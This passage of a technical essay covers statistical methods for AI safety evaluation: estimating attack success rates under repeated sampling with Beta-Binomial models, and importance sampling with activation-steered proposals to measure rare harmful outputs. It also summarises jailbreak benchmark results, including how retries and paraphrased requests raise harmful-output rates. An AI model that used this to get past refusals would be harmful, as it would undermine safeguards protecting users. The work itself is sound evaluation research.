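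Tests on deep linear networks cannot settle this dispute because the networks' degeneracy is exact by construction. These networks also lack minima like that of w⁴. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the LLC of a deep linear network is always half the number of directions in which the loss rises, while in other models it can be lower. Their benchmark provides good evidence about the sampler but little evidence about whether real networks are close enough to the theory's limit.

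The essay still credits the estimator with tracking the difference between networks that learn a general rule for modular addition and networks that memorise the answers. Many researchers have stopped treating nβ as determined by the theory. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) treats n, β and the strength of the restraint, γ, as settings to choose. This is reasonable as long as researchers report the settings with the result and keep them the same across a comparison. Changing nβ or γ changes the quantity being estimated, so a difference between networks measured at different values might come entirely from the settings.

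### Rankings over training

Most uses of the LLC need only comparisons. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were all associated with a lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. They could not check the absolute LLC values, but a bias shared by all the runs would not change this pattern.

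Comparing stages of one training run is riskier because the network may not be at a minimum. If the loss still slopes downhill at w₀, the chain moves to weights with lower loss, and the estimate can turn negative. For a loss with constant slope g and a restraining prior of width h, Cai shows that the estimate equals −(nβ)²h²g². With nβ = 8,686, a width of 0.1 and a slope of only 0.01, the estimate is −75.

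Using the variance of the losses avoids this problem because it needs no baseline. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so at a minimum of the loss, multiplying the variance by (nβ)² also gives λ. However, noise from small batches adds to the variance. Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several independent batches at each step, estimates the noise from how much the results differ, and subtracts it.

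Cai applied these methods to five small networks during training on handwritten digits. The table gives the averages over the five networks.

| Method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss minus loss at the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean loss minus lowest loss on the path | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean loss minus lowest loss at the end of training | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
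| Variance of the loss, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance of the loss, corrected for noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the standard estimate in the top row rises by almost half. Changing only the baseline makes it fall. The uncorrected variance also falls, but batch noise made up 77.5% of it at epoch 40, and the corrected variance rises. This rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and prior width, but it disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss that varied linearly with the weights, so it may reflect a remaining slope and not a change in complexity. Anyone who reports that a network became simpler late in training should therefore show that the conclusion holds under more than one baseline.

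### Does a correct LLC vouch for the samples?

Hitchcock and Hoogland present recovery of a known local learning coefficient (LLC) as a measure of how faithfully a sampler represents the local posterior. If the sampler's estimate misses the known value by more than the finite-data gap, its samples are wrong. A match doesn't establish that the samples are right, because the estimate depends on them only through their average loss.

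If two independent weights each have variance 1 in the posterior, and nβ times the excess loss is (w₁² + w₂²)/2, then the LLC is 1. A sampler that gives w₁ a variance of 1.5 and w₂ a variance of 0.5 also returns an estimate of 1, although both variances are off by 50%. A sampler could even get every statistic of the loss right with all its samples in one direction from the minimum, as long as their distances from the minimum had the right distribution.

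These errors matter when researchers use the same samples to calculate covariances. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, want to know how a training example affects a trained model. They multiply the example's loss ℓᵢ by a weight βᵢ, normally 1, and ask how the posterior average of some quantity φ changes as βᵢ changes. Because the posterior density is proportional to exp(−Σβᵢℓᵢ) times the prior, differentiating gives

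$$\frac{\partial \operatorname{E}[\varphi]}{\partial\beta_i}=\operatorname{E}[\varphi]\operatorname{E}[\ell_i]-\operatorname{E}[\varphi\,\ell_i]=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\varphi).$$

If φ is the loss on a test question, a strongly positive covariance means that giving the training example more weight would lower that loss.

In the two-weight case, suppose one example's loss varies with w₁ + w₂ and another's with w₁ − w₂. The true covariance of the two losses is Var(w₁) − Var(w₂) = 0, so neither example influences the other. The faulty sampler gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, a correlation of 0.5, so it would link two unrelated examples. Its LLC would still be correct and so would not reveal the error.

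Susceptibilities use the same kind of calculation. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced them for small language models to measure how a component of the network, such as an attention head, responds to changes in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculates them for 780,000 pieces of text, as covariances between a quantity defined for each attention head and the loss on single tokens. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses them, with SGLD samples from the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 9B, to remove biases from reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training.

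### How the covariances hold up

The most direct evidence comes from Kreer and colleagues, who retrained image classifiers on many random subsets of a dataset and checked how well the influence scores predicted the resulting losses. Their method performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence functions, which use the curvature of the loss instead of samples. It was slightly worse on larger datasets, within the margin of error, and slightly better on smaller ones. The results were stable over a wide range of sampler settings. So covariances from SGLD can be good enough to predict how changing the training data affects the loss, at least for a classifier with about two million weights.

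On Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, their method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the greater difficulty of sampling from language models. That is plausible, but the retraining scores can't distinguish sampling errors from other faults in the method. Pythia-14M is smaller than many of the deep linear networks on which SGLD-type samplers recovered the LLC, so recovering the LLC in networks of a given size is a poor guide to how well a sampler will estimate covariances in a different kind of network.

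For larger language models, Kreer and colleagues compared their method with EK-FAC only on speed and memory, because retraining would have taken too much compute. Their method was about a hundred times faster on the largest models, which had up to 2.8 billion weights. They also showed that it links words with their translations and numerals with their spellings. This is encouraging, but a sampler could find strong relationships and still get weaker ones wrong.

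Covariances are also more sensitive than means to the step size. In Cai's one-weight model, a step size that makes the mean-based LLC 5% too high makes the variance-based one 11% too high. Converting each covariance to a correlation, by dividing it by the two standard deviations, removes errors that inflate all variances and covariances by the same factor. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found that correlations were more stable over training than raw covariances. Correlations don't help when the sampler gets directions wrong, as in the two-weight example, where the false correlation of 0.5 remains.

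The settings raise the same difficulty here as they do for the LLC. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) chose the step size, nβ and γ by searching over many values, separately for its two kinds of model. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a rigorous way to choose β and γ, which are part of the definition of the posterior. If two reasonable choices give different lists of the most influential training examples, more sampling will not show which list to use. Retraining without the examples on each list would, and for one decision about a small model this takes only a few runs.

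## Measuring how failures are spread across prompts

Sampling a language model's outputs is easier than sampling its weights, because every output comes from the distribution the evaluator wants to study. But most evaluations sample very few outputs per prompt, so they provide little information about how θ varies between prompts.

### What K outputs per prompt can identify

With one output per prompt, the evaluator learns only the share of prompts that failed, whose expected value is E[θ]. With two outputs per prompt, the evaluator also learns the share that failed both times, whose expected value is E[θ²]. In general, a randomly chosen prompt fails r times in K outputs with probability

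$$\binom{K}{r}\operatorname{E}\left[\theta^r(1-\theta)^{K-r}\right].$$

When multiplied out, this expression contains no power of θ above θ^K. So from K outputs per prompt, we can learn only the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^K (the first K moments of the distribution).

ASR@N is 1 − E[(1 − θ)^N], which contains powers up to the N-th and so needs N moments. If N is at most K, the evaluator can estimate it without any further assumption. For a prompt with r failures in K outputs, the chance that N of those outputs, picked at random, include at least one failure is

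$$1-\binom{K-r}{N}\bigg/\binom{K}{N}.$$

With 3 failures in 50 outputs and N = 5, this is 27.6%. Averaging over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@N.

For N above K, the data can be consistent with very different answers. Suppose model D fails half the time on 20% of prompts and never on the rest. Model E fails 60% of the time on 4 prompts in every 29, and 2% of the time on the other 25.

| | Model D | Model E |
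|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 10% | 10% |
| ASR@2 | 15% | 15% |
| ASR@3 | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| ASR@100 | 20% | 89% |

With two outputs per prompt, an evaluator could not tell these models apart, however many prompts they used. A third output makes the models distinguishable, but the difference is only half a percentage point, so the evaluator would need thousands of prompts to detect it.

Levi (2024) points out in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* that the success curve, if known for every number of tries, would determine the whole distribution of θ. Nobody can measure the whole curve, so any prediction beyond K tries depends on an assumption about the distribution's shape.

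### Why a histogram of raw rates is too wide

Each prompt's raw failure rate, its failures divided by its outputs, differs from its θ because of sampling noise. This noise makes the variance of the raw rates exceed Var(θ) by E[θ(1 − θ)]/K, the within-prompt term from earlier, so a plot of the raw rates overstates the spread of θ.

In model A from earlier, θ is 1% for every prompt. With ten outputs per prompt, about 90% of prompts have a raw rate of 0%, 9% have a rate of 10%, and a few have 20%. The histogram seems to show a small group of risky prompts among many safe ones, although all the prompts are equally risky.

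Extrapolating from these rates makes the model look much safer than it is. It treats prompts with no observed failures as if they could never fail, and the others are almost certain to fail within 100 tries, so the predicted ASR@100 is 9.6%, compared with a true value of 63.4%.

A Beta-Binomial model takes the noise into account. It assumes that the values of θ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β). A small α puts many prompts near θ = 0, a small β puts many near θ = 1, and if both are large, θ is nearly the same for every prompt. Given θ, the number of failures in K independent outputs is binomial. Averaging over θ gives the probability of r failures:

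$$P(r)=\binom{K}{r}\frac{B(\alpha+r,\;\beta+K-r)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the distribution's probabilities add up to one. The evaluator then chooses the α and β that make the observed counts for all prompts most probable. Because the formula already includes binomial noise, the fit doesn't mistake it for differences between prompts. Given enough data from model A, it would return very large parameters, meaning practically no spread.

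This is a hierarchical model of the kind Kher and colleagues left to future work, since it learns the prior from all the prompts together. Its estimates can still be wrong when there are few outputs per prompt. With two, it fits the same values, α = 0.125 and β = 1.125, to models D and E. These imply an ASR@100 of 46%, which is far too high for D and far too low for E.

Estimating the spread also requires more than one output per prompt, although one was the most efficient choice for estimating the mean when prompts were free. Feng and colleagues calculated that, for α = 0.4 and β = 4, a total of 10,000 outputs gives the smallest error in α when split into about ten outputs on each of 1,000 prompts. In their experiments with about 800 attempts in total, 80 requests with ten attempts each gave better predictions than 40 requests with 20 or 159 with five.

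### How ASR@N grows

Under a Beta distribution, the expected share of prompts that survive N tries is

$$\operatorname{E}[(1-\theta)^N]=\frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta+N-1}\,d\theta=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

Writing the Beta functions in terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, turns this into

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

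When N is large, adding 1 to the argument of Γ multiplies its value by about N, and adding α multiplies it by about N^α. The second fraction is therefore close to N^(−α), which gives the large-N law:

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean of θ is 9.1%. The law gives an ASR@N of about 73% at N = 100 and 89% at N = 1,000. The table uses the exact formula, which gives a slightly different value at N = 100.

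| Tries | Beta distribution, α = 0.4, β = 4 | Every prompt has θ = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | practically 100% |

When θ varies across prompts, the share of prompts that have failed at least once grows more slowly with N. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex (upward-bending) function is at least as large as the function of the average. For N ≥ 2, (1 − θ)^N is convex in θ, so the share of prompts with no failures in N tries is at least (1 − E[θ])^N. The risky prompts fail early, and retrying them after that doesn't increase the share that have failed. The prompts with no failures after 100 tries have an average θ of only 0.38%.

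Raw rates are too spread out, so by the same inequality they give predictions that are too low. With 100 outputs per prompt from this distribution, the predicted ASR@1000 would be 74%, barely different from the ASR@100.

Each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the surviving share by 10^(−α), which is 0.40 here. A smaller α therefore means slower growth at large N. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means fast growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

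The average number of tries until the first failure is also a poor statistic when the curve is slow. Half the prompts in the example fail within 18 tries, but the average is infinite. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average is infinite whenever α is below 1. An evaluator who stops at 1,000 tries would get a finite average, but it would depend mostly on that cutoff.

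### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta model on 159 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. They used three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, for twelve combinations in total. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then picked 100 of those attempts per request at random, predicted ASR@1000 from them, and repeated this five times.

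Their preferred estimate takes only α from the fit and starts from the measured ASR@K:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\text{ASR@}K)\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If the measured ASR@100 is 73.6%, all 100 tries failed on 26.4% of prompts. With α = 0.4, ten times as many tries would reduce this share to 10.5%, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 89.5%. Starting from a measured value limits the error if the Beta distribution fits poorly at small N.

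The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for predictions from raw rates. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the twelve errors in its results average 1.66. In another comparison in the paper, which also used 100 attempts to predict results at 1,000, the errors were 1.8 and 9.4 points. The improvement is large on any of these figures.

The remaining errors mostly make the models look too safe. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, and the worst was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The true figure itself depends on the judge. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@1000 was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other, a bigger gap than any prediction error.

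Feng and colleagues also propose a confidence interval, found by putting the two ends of the interval for α into the formula. If α is 0.4 ± 0.1, the example's ASR@1000 is between 86.8% and 91.7%. This method treats the measured ASR@100 as exact. For a claim about harmful requests in general, an ASR@100 of 73.6% from 159 requests has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the interval should be wider.

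The fitted parameters explain why the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini discussed earlier switched rank within 15 attempts. The figures below follow from these parameters, except for ASR@1000, which was measured.

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.16 and 0.44 | 0.37 and 2.14 |
| ASR@1 | 27% | 15% |
| ASR@15 | 52% | 56% |
| Measured ASR@1000 | 75% | 93% |
| Tries needed to reach 95% | about 20 million | about 6,000 |

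The first attack works nearly every time on some requests and almost never on many others, so retries add little. The second is less likely to work on any one try, but it succeeds on more requests when retried. An evaluator who reported only ASR@1 would rank the first attack as more dangerous, which is correct for a single attempt but wrong for an attacker who keeps retrying.

The last row is reliable only if the Beta assumption holds. Feng and colleagues checked predictions of this kind in three cases, using 200 attempts per request to predict how many were needed to reach 95%. The predictions were off by 4% to 19%, but the true answers were all between 223 and 484 attempts, so these checks provide little evidence about the accuracy of a prediction of 20 million.

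### Why the curve depends on prompts that rarely fail

The power law N^(−α) does not require a Beta distribution. Meir and colleagues give a short derivation for any distribution whose density near θ = 0 is approximately cθ^(α−1), where c is a constant. For large N, (1 − θ)^N is close to e^(−Nθ), which is nearly zero unless θ is about 1/N or smaller. Only the density near zero matters, so the surviving share is approximately

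$$\int_0^\infty e^{-N\theta}\,c\,\theta^{\alpha-1}\,d\theta=c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves the result in both directions. If the density near zero behaves like Cθ^(b−1), then −log(ASR@N) approaches CΓ(b)N^(−b) as N grows. Conversely, if −log(ASR@N) approaches AN^(−b), then under mild conditions the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(b))θ^(b−1). The logarithm makes little difference because −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to the surviving share, 1 − ASR@N, when ASR@N is close to 1.

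Earlier studies of mathematics problems and of jailbreaks had both found power laws in the average success rate. But if each try at a prompt succeeds with probability θ, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. To explain this difference, Schaeffer and colleagues examined the data for 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, and found that the individual curves did fall exponentially. Their average falls more slowly because, as N grows, it depends on prompts with smaller and smaller θ.

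Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this explanation. Every harmful prompt succeeded against it within the allowed attempts, so no group of prompts had a tiny θ, and its ASR@N rose faster than a power law would predict.

The theorem is hard for an evaluator to apply directly because the exponent depends on prompts that fail too rarely to measure. With 100 outputs per prompt, an evaluator can hardly distinguish θ = 0.001 from θ = 0.00001. Schaeffer and colleagues count the prompts whose θ is too small to resolve, rather than estimating θ for each one, and fit a distribution that puts the right share of prompts in that range. In simulations with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes.

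They also needed a third parameter for the largest possible θ. An ordinary two-parameter Beta distribution always extends up to 1, but in most of their datasets no prompt had a success probability near 1, and the maximum was more like 0.01 or 0.1. It is therefore worth checking the fit at the top of the range as well as near zero.

A power law cannot continue forever on a fixed list of prompts. Once N is far above the reciprocal of the smallest nonzero θ on the list, every prompt that can fail has failed and the curve is flat.

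### Stress tests on benchmark prompts

Two studies from 2026 applied repeated sampling to AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark with prompts for many categories of risk. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) first scored models in the usual way, with three outputs per prompt at temperature zero. On 90 prompts, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978, where 1 is perfect. With 100 outputs for each of the same prompts, the failure rate was 7.8% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.5% for Gemma 3N E4B, which is 2.5 times as high even though the two models' scores were almost the same.

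The size of that factor depends on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Also failing to refuse clearly | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Broadwater attributes the contrast to the number of outputs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because extra outputs make an average more precise without changing its expected value. The labels from the 100-output run imply average scores of about 0.92 and 0.88 on the benchmark's scale. The three-output scores are higher by 0.065 and 0.10, at least four standard errors each, so something else probably differed between the two runs, perhaps the scoring. The study is good evidence that failure rates can differ when scores are similar, but weak evidence that taking too few outputs caused the contrast.

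Drawing more outputs per prompt can reveal more failing prompts even when the average failure rate barely changes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) drew five outputs for each of 5,694 prompts, then 150 more per prompt in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average failure rate was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate was 0.63% in both runs, but the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

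These counts also allow an independent check of the Beta model. A Beta distribution that matches the average rate and the number of failing prompts in the five-output run gives a prediction for the 150-output run:

| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 outputs | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from raw rates | 771 | 84 |
| Predicted from the Beta distribution | about 1,460 | about 210 |
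| Predicted if every prompt had the average θ | 5,694 | about 3,490 |
| Observed | 1,554 | 290 |

The Beta prediction is by far the best of the three for both models. It is 6% too low for Qwen and 28% too low for Gemma, though the Gemma fit uses only 84 failing prompts, so chance could explain some of the gap. Both errors understate the risk, as do most of the errors in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

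Some of the observed failures may also be the judge's mistakes. One researcher labelled 200 responses by hand, and about 19% of those the judge had flagged were not failures. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless outputs, 4.4% of harmless prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 outputs, compared with the observed share of 5.1% for Gemma.

A Beta-Binomial fit treats all prompts with no failures in five outputs alike, but their text can help predict which ones will fail later. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-output results and used it to rank these prompts by risk. For Qwen, 40.8% of the riskiest tenth failed in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had not failed before. An evaluator who can generate more outputs for only some prompts should therefore choose them by predicted risk rather than at random. A Beta-Binomial model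 can also use such predictions. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning models, gives each question its own Beta distribution, with a mean that depends on a predicted chance of success.

### Prompts that never fail

Feng and colleagues tested whether a Beta distribution was consistent with the counts in each of their twelve combinations. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed, partly because too many requests had rates near 0 or 1. The prediction errors in these last three cases were 6.1, 0.5 and 2.3 points, and 6.1 was the largest error of the twelve. A poor fit is therefore a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the prediction is bad.

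Passing the test is limited evidence for a Beta distribution, because the counts provide little information about very small θ. Under a Beta distribution, no prompt has a θ of exactly zero, so ASR@N always approaches 100% as N grows. But some requests may be immune, for example because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share π of prompts has θ = 0 and the rest follow a Beta distribution. ASR@N then levels off at 1 − π. Levi's earlier model of repeated attempts also allowed for a ceiling below 100%.

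It can be very hard to tell from the data whether such a ceiling exists. Compare the earlier example with a model in which 15% of prompts are immune and the others have α = 0.68 and β = 5.7:

| Tries | No immune prompts | 15% immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 43% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 84% |

With 159 requests and 100 attempts each, about 42 requests would have no failures whether none were immune or 15% were. About 16 would have exactly one failure if none were immune, and about 12 if 15% were. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

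The curve is also ambiguous about whether θ varies across prompts. Levi shows that a model with the same θ for every prompt but correlated repeated attempts fits success curves about as well as a model in which θ varies. Such correlation is less plausible when every attempt starts in a fresh conversation, so evaluators should report whether they did this.

To find out whether some prompts are immune, the evaluator can use the remaining attempts on the prompts that have not failed yet. In the example, 900 more attempts on each of the 42 remaining requests would total 37,800, compared with 143,100 for all 159. About 25 of the 42 would fail if none were immune, and about 14 would fail if 15% of the original 159 were immune. People need to check these new failures, because if a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, an immune request has a 59% chance of appearing to fail within 900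 attempts.

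## Estimating the probability of rare outputs to one prompt

Sampling a prompt repeatedly is a practical way to estimate its failure probability, θ, only when θ is not too small. With n outputs sampled directly from the model, the relative standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(nθ), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/θ outputs. That is 10,000 outputs if θ is 1%, and a million if θ is 0.01%. For a probability of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that about 10¹¹ outputs are needed. Probabilities this small can still matter when the same prompt runs very often. An agent instruction with θ = 10⁻⁶ that runs 100 million times a day fails about 100 times daily.

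### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling takes its outputs from a second model, called the proposal, which fails often, and then corrects for the switch:

1. Draw n outputs from the proposal.
2. Have the judge label each one, with h(x) = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
3. Calculate the probability of each output under the target model, p(x), and under the proposal, q(x), by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
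4. Give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x).
5. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by n.

As a formula,

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

The proposal produces x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight, so the expected value of the estimate is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all outputs, which is θ. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every failure the target model can produce (the support condition). If the proposal can never produce a certain kind of failure, the estimate leaves out that kind, no matter how many outputs the evaluator draws.

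Suppose the target model can respond to a harmful request only by refusing, giving the instructions as a list, or giving them inside a story. Its θ is 0.1%, and most of that comes from stories. The table compares two proposals that both fail half the time.

| | Target model | Even proposal | Lopsided proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| List | 0.02% | 10% | 49.99% |
| Story | 0.08% | 40% | 0.01% |
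| Weight of a list | 1 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| Weight of a story | 1 | 0.002 | 8 |
| Outputs needed for 10% relative error | 99,900 | 100 | about 640,000 |

If six of ten outputs from the even proposal are failures, the estimate is 6 × 0.002/10 = 0.12%, already close to the true probability. The lopsided proposal produces failures just as often but needs six times as many outputs as plain sampling.

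Yang and colleagues split the variance in a way that explains the difference. If the proposal fails with probability r, then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\theta^2}=\frac1n\left(\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right).$$

The first term is large when the proposal rarely fails. The second contains χ², which measures the mismatch between the two models' failures. It is the average of (r − 1)² over the proposal's failures, where r is a failure's share of the target's failures divided by its share of the proposal's. χ² is zero for the even proposal, which keeps the target's ratio of one list to four stories, and about 3,200 for the lopsided one. A good proposal therefore has to fail often and in the same ways as the target.

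### Why too few draws usually give a low estimate

An evaluator who draws 1,000 outputs from the lopsided proposal has a 90% chance of seeing no stories. The sample then contains about 500 lists, each with a weight of 0.0004, and the estimate is about 0.02%. That is five times too low, but the standard error calculated from the same sample is only 3% of the estimate. Most of the remaining runs contain one story, which adds 8/1,000 and raises the estimate to about 0.82%, eight times too high. The estimator is unbiased, but this means only that its average over all runs is exactly right.

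*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number of draws needed is roughly e^D, where D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, D is the average, over the target's failures, of the logarithm of the ratio of each failure's share of those failures to its probability under the proposal. With far fewer draws than e^D, the estimate will very probably be too low. The even proposal has an e^D of 2, and the lopsided one has an e^D of about 1,100.

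The rule is accurate when the logarithms stay close to their average, which they don't in this example. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate converges if and only if n is large compared with the ratio itself for nearly all of the target's failures. For a story, the ratio is 0.8/0.0001 = 8,000, so the lopsided proposal needs tens of thousands of draws to give even a roughly reliable estimate.

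An evaluator can't calculate these numbers without already knowing how the target fails, and the usual checks on the sample can miss an inaccurate estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below the tolerance, whether or not the estimate is accurate. This sample size is the same for every problem of a given scale. It is astronomically large in their proof, but they also show the effect in a simulation of ordinary size, which used 100 flips of a fair coin to represent 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and didn't reflect the real error.

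They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate if this average is below, say, 1%. This worked well in the coin example. But 500 equally weighted lists would also pass, since each has only 0.2% of the total weight, and the authors give a similar counterexample themselves. Yang and colleagues make the same point about effective sample size, which can be high even when the proposal misses a whole class of failures. A better test is to build a second proposal by a different method, since it is less likely to miss the same failures.

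### 313 requests with 10,000 outputs each

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to real safety failures. Their starting point was the repeated sampling of 313 harmful requests described earlier, with these results for each model:

| Model | Requests answered harmfully by greedy decoding | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
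| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also depended on the number of outputs per request. The larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen when that number was small, but to more requests when it exceeded 1,000.

To get a proposal, the researchers shift the target model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. A stronger shift produces more failures, but they resemble the target's own failures less. So the researchers mix the altered model's token probabilities with the target's, and sample from the target alone after the opening tokens. Mixing ensures that the support condition holds. Every token after the opening is equally likely under the proposal and the target, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. If the target supplied half the probability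 for the first ten tokens and all of it afterwards, no weight could exceed 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The researchers choose the strength of each adjustment using a tenth of the requests, then use one proposal per target model for all the requests.

With 500 to 1,000 outputs per request, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain outputs, so they needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. If θ is 0.01%, 500 plain outputs would contain no failures 95% of the time. The reduction doesn't account for the work of choosing the proposal, and it depends partly on which sample sizes were compared.

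They also tested two kinds of failure on ordinary questions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 questions for each and two target models. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

### What an estimate of 5 in a trillion means

One published estimate is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², for Phi-4 and a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Plain sampling can't check an estimate this small. Even when 10 of 10,000 plain outputs are failures, the exact 95% interval for θ runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. If none of the 10,000 are failures, θ is probably below 0.03% by the zero-failure bound described earlier, a range that includes both 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹².

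The comparison also left out requests with no failures in 10,000 plain outputs. A request with θ = 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its plain estimate is at least 10⁻⁴, ten times the true value. Agreement on the included requests is therefore good evidence for the method when θ is well above 10⁻⁴, but weak evidence when θ is smaller.

Even a tiny estimate gives a lower bound on θ. The estimate is never negative and its average is θ, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 10% chance of being ten times θ or more. We can be 90% confident that θ is at least a tenth of the estimate, here 5 × 10⁻¹³, provided the judge is right. The estimate gives no matching upper bound, because the proposal may have missed the target's most likely failures. If 10,000 plain outputs were all clean, they would give an upper bound, but the range between the two bounds would still span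 almost nine orders of magnitude. An estimate of zero, which Qwen2.5-7B got on the same request, gives no lower bound.

The judge's mistakes can matter more than any of this. In the three-response example, a refusal drawn from the even proposal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 draws, the estimate rises by 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the true θ. Correcting for the judge's average error rate, as in the earlier section, is hard here because the judge labels the proposal's outputs, and it may make different errors on those than on the target's. A simpler safeguard is for a person to read the flagged outputs with the largest weights, since a few of them can make up most of the estimate.

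### The same request in other words

Cheaper estimates let Angell and colleagues test how much θ depends on wording. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests (it refused the other four). The paraphrases weren't meant as attacks, but many of them changed θ by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimates were:

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 paraphrases |
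|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked with plain sampling on 100 of the requests, drawing 100 outputs for each wording. The check showed that much of the effect is real. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful output for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

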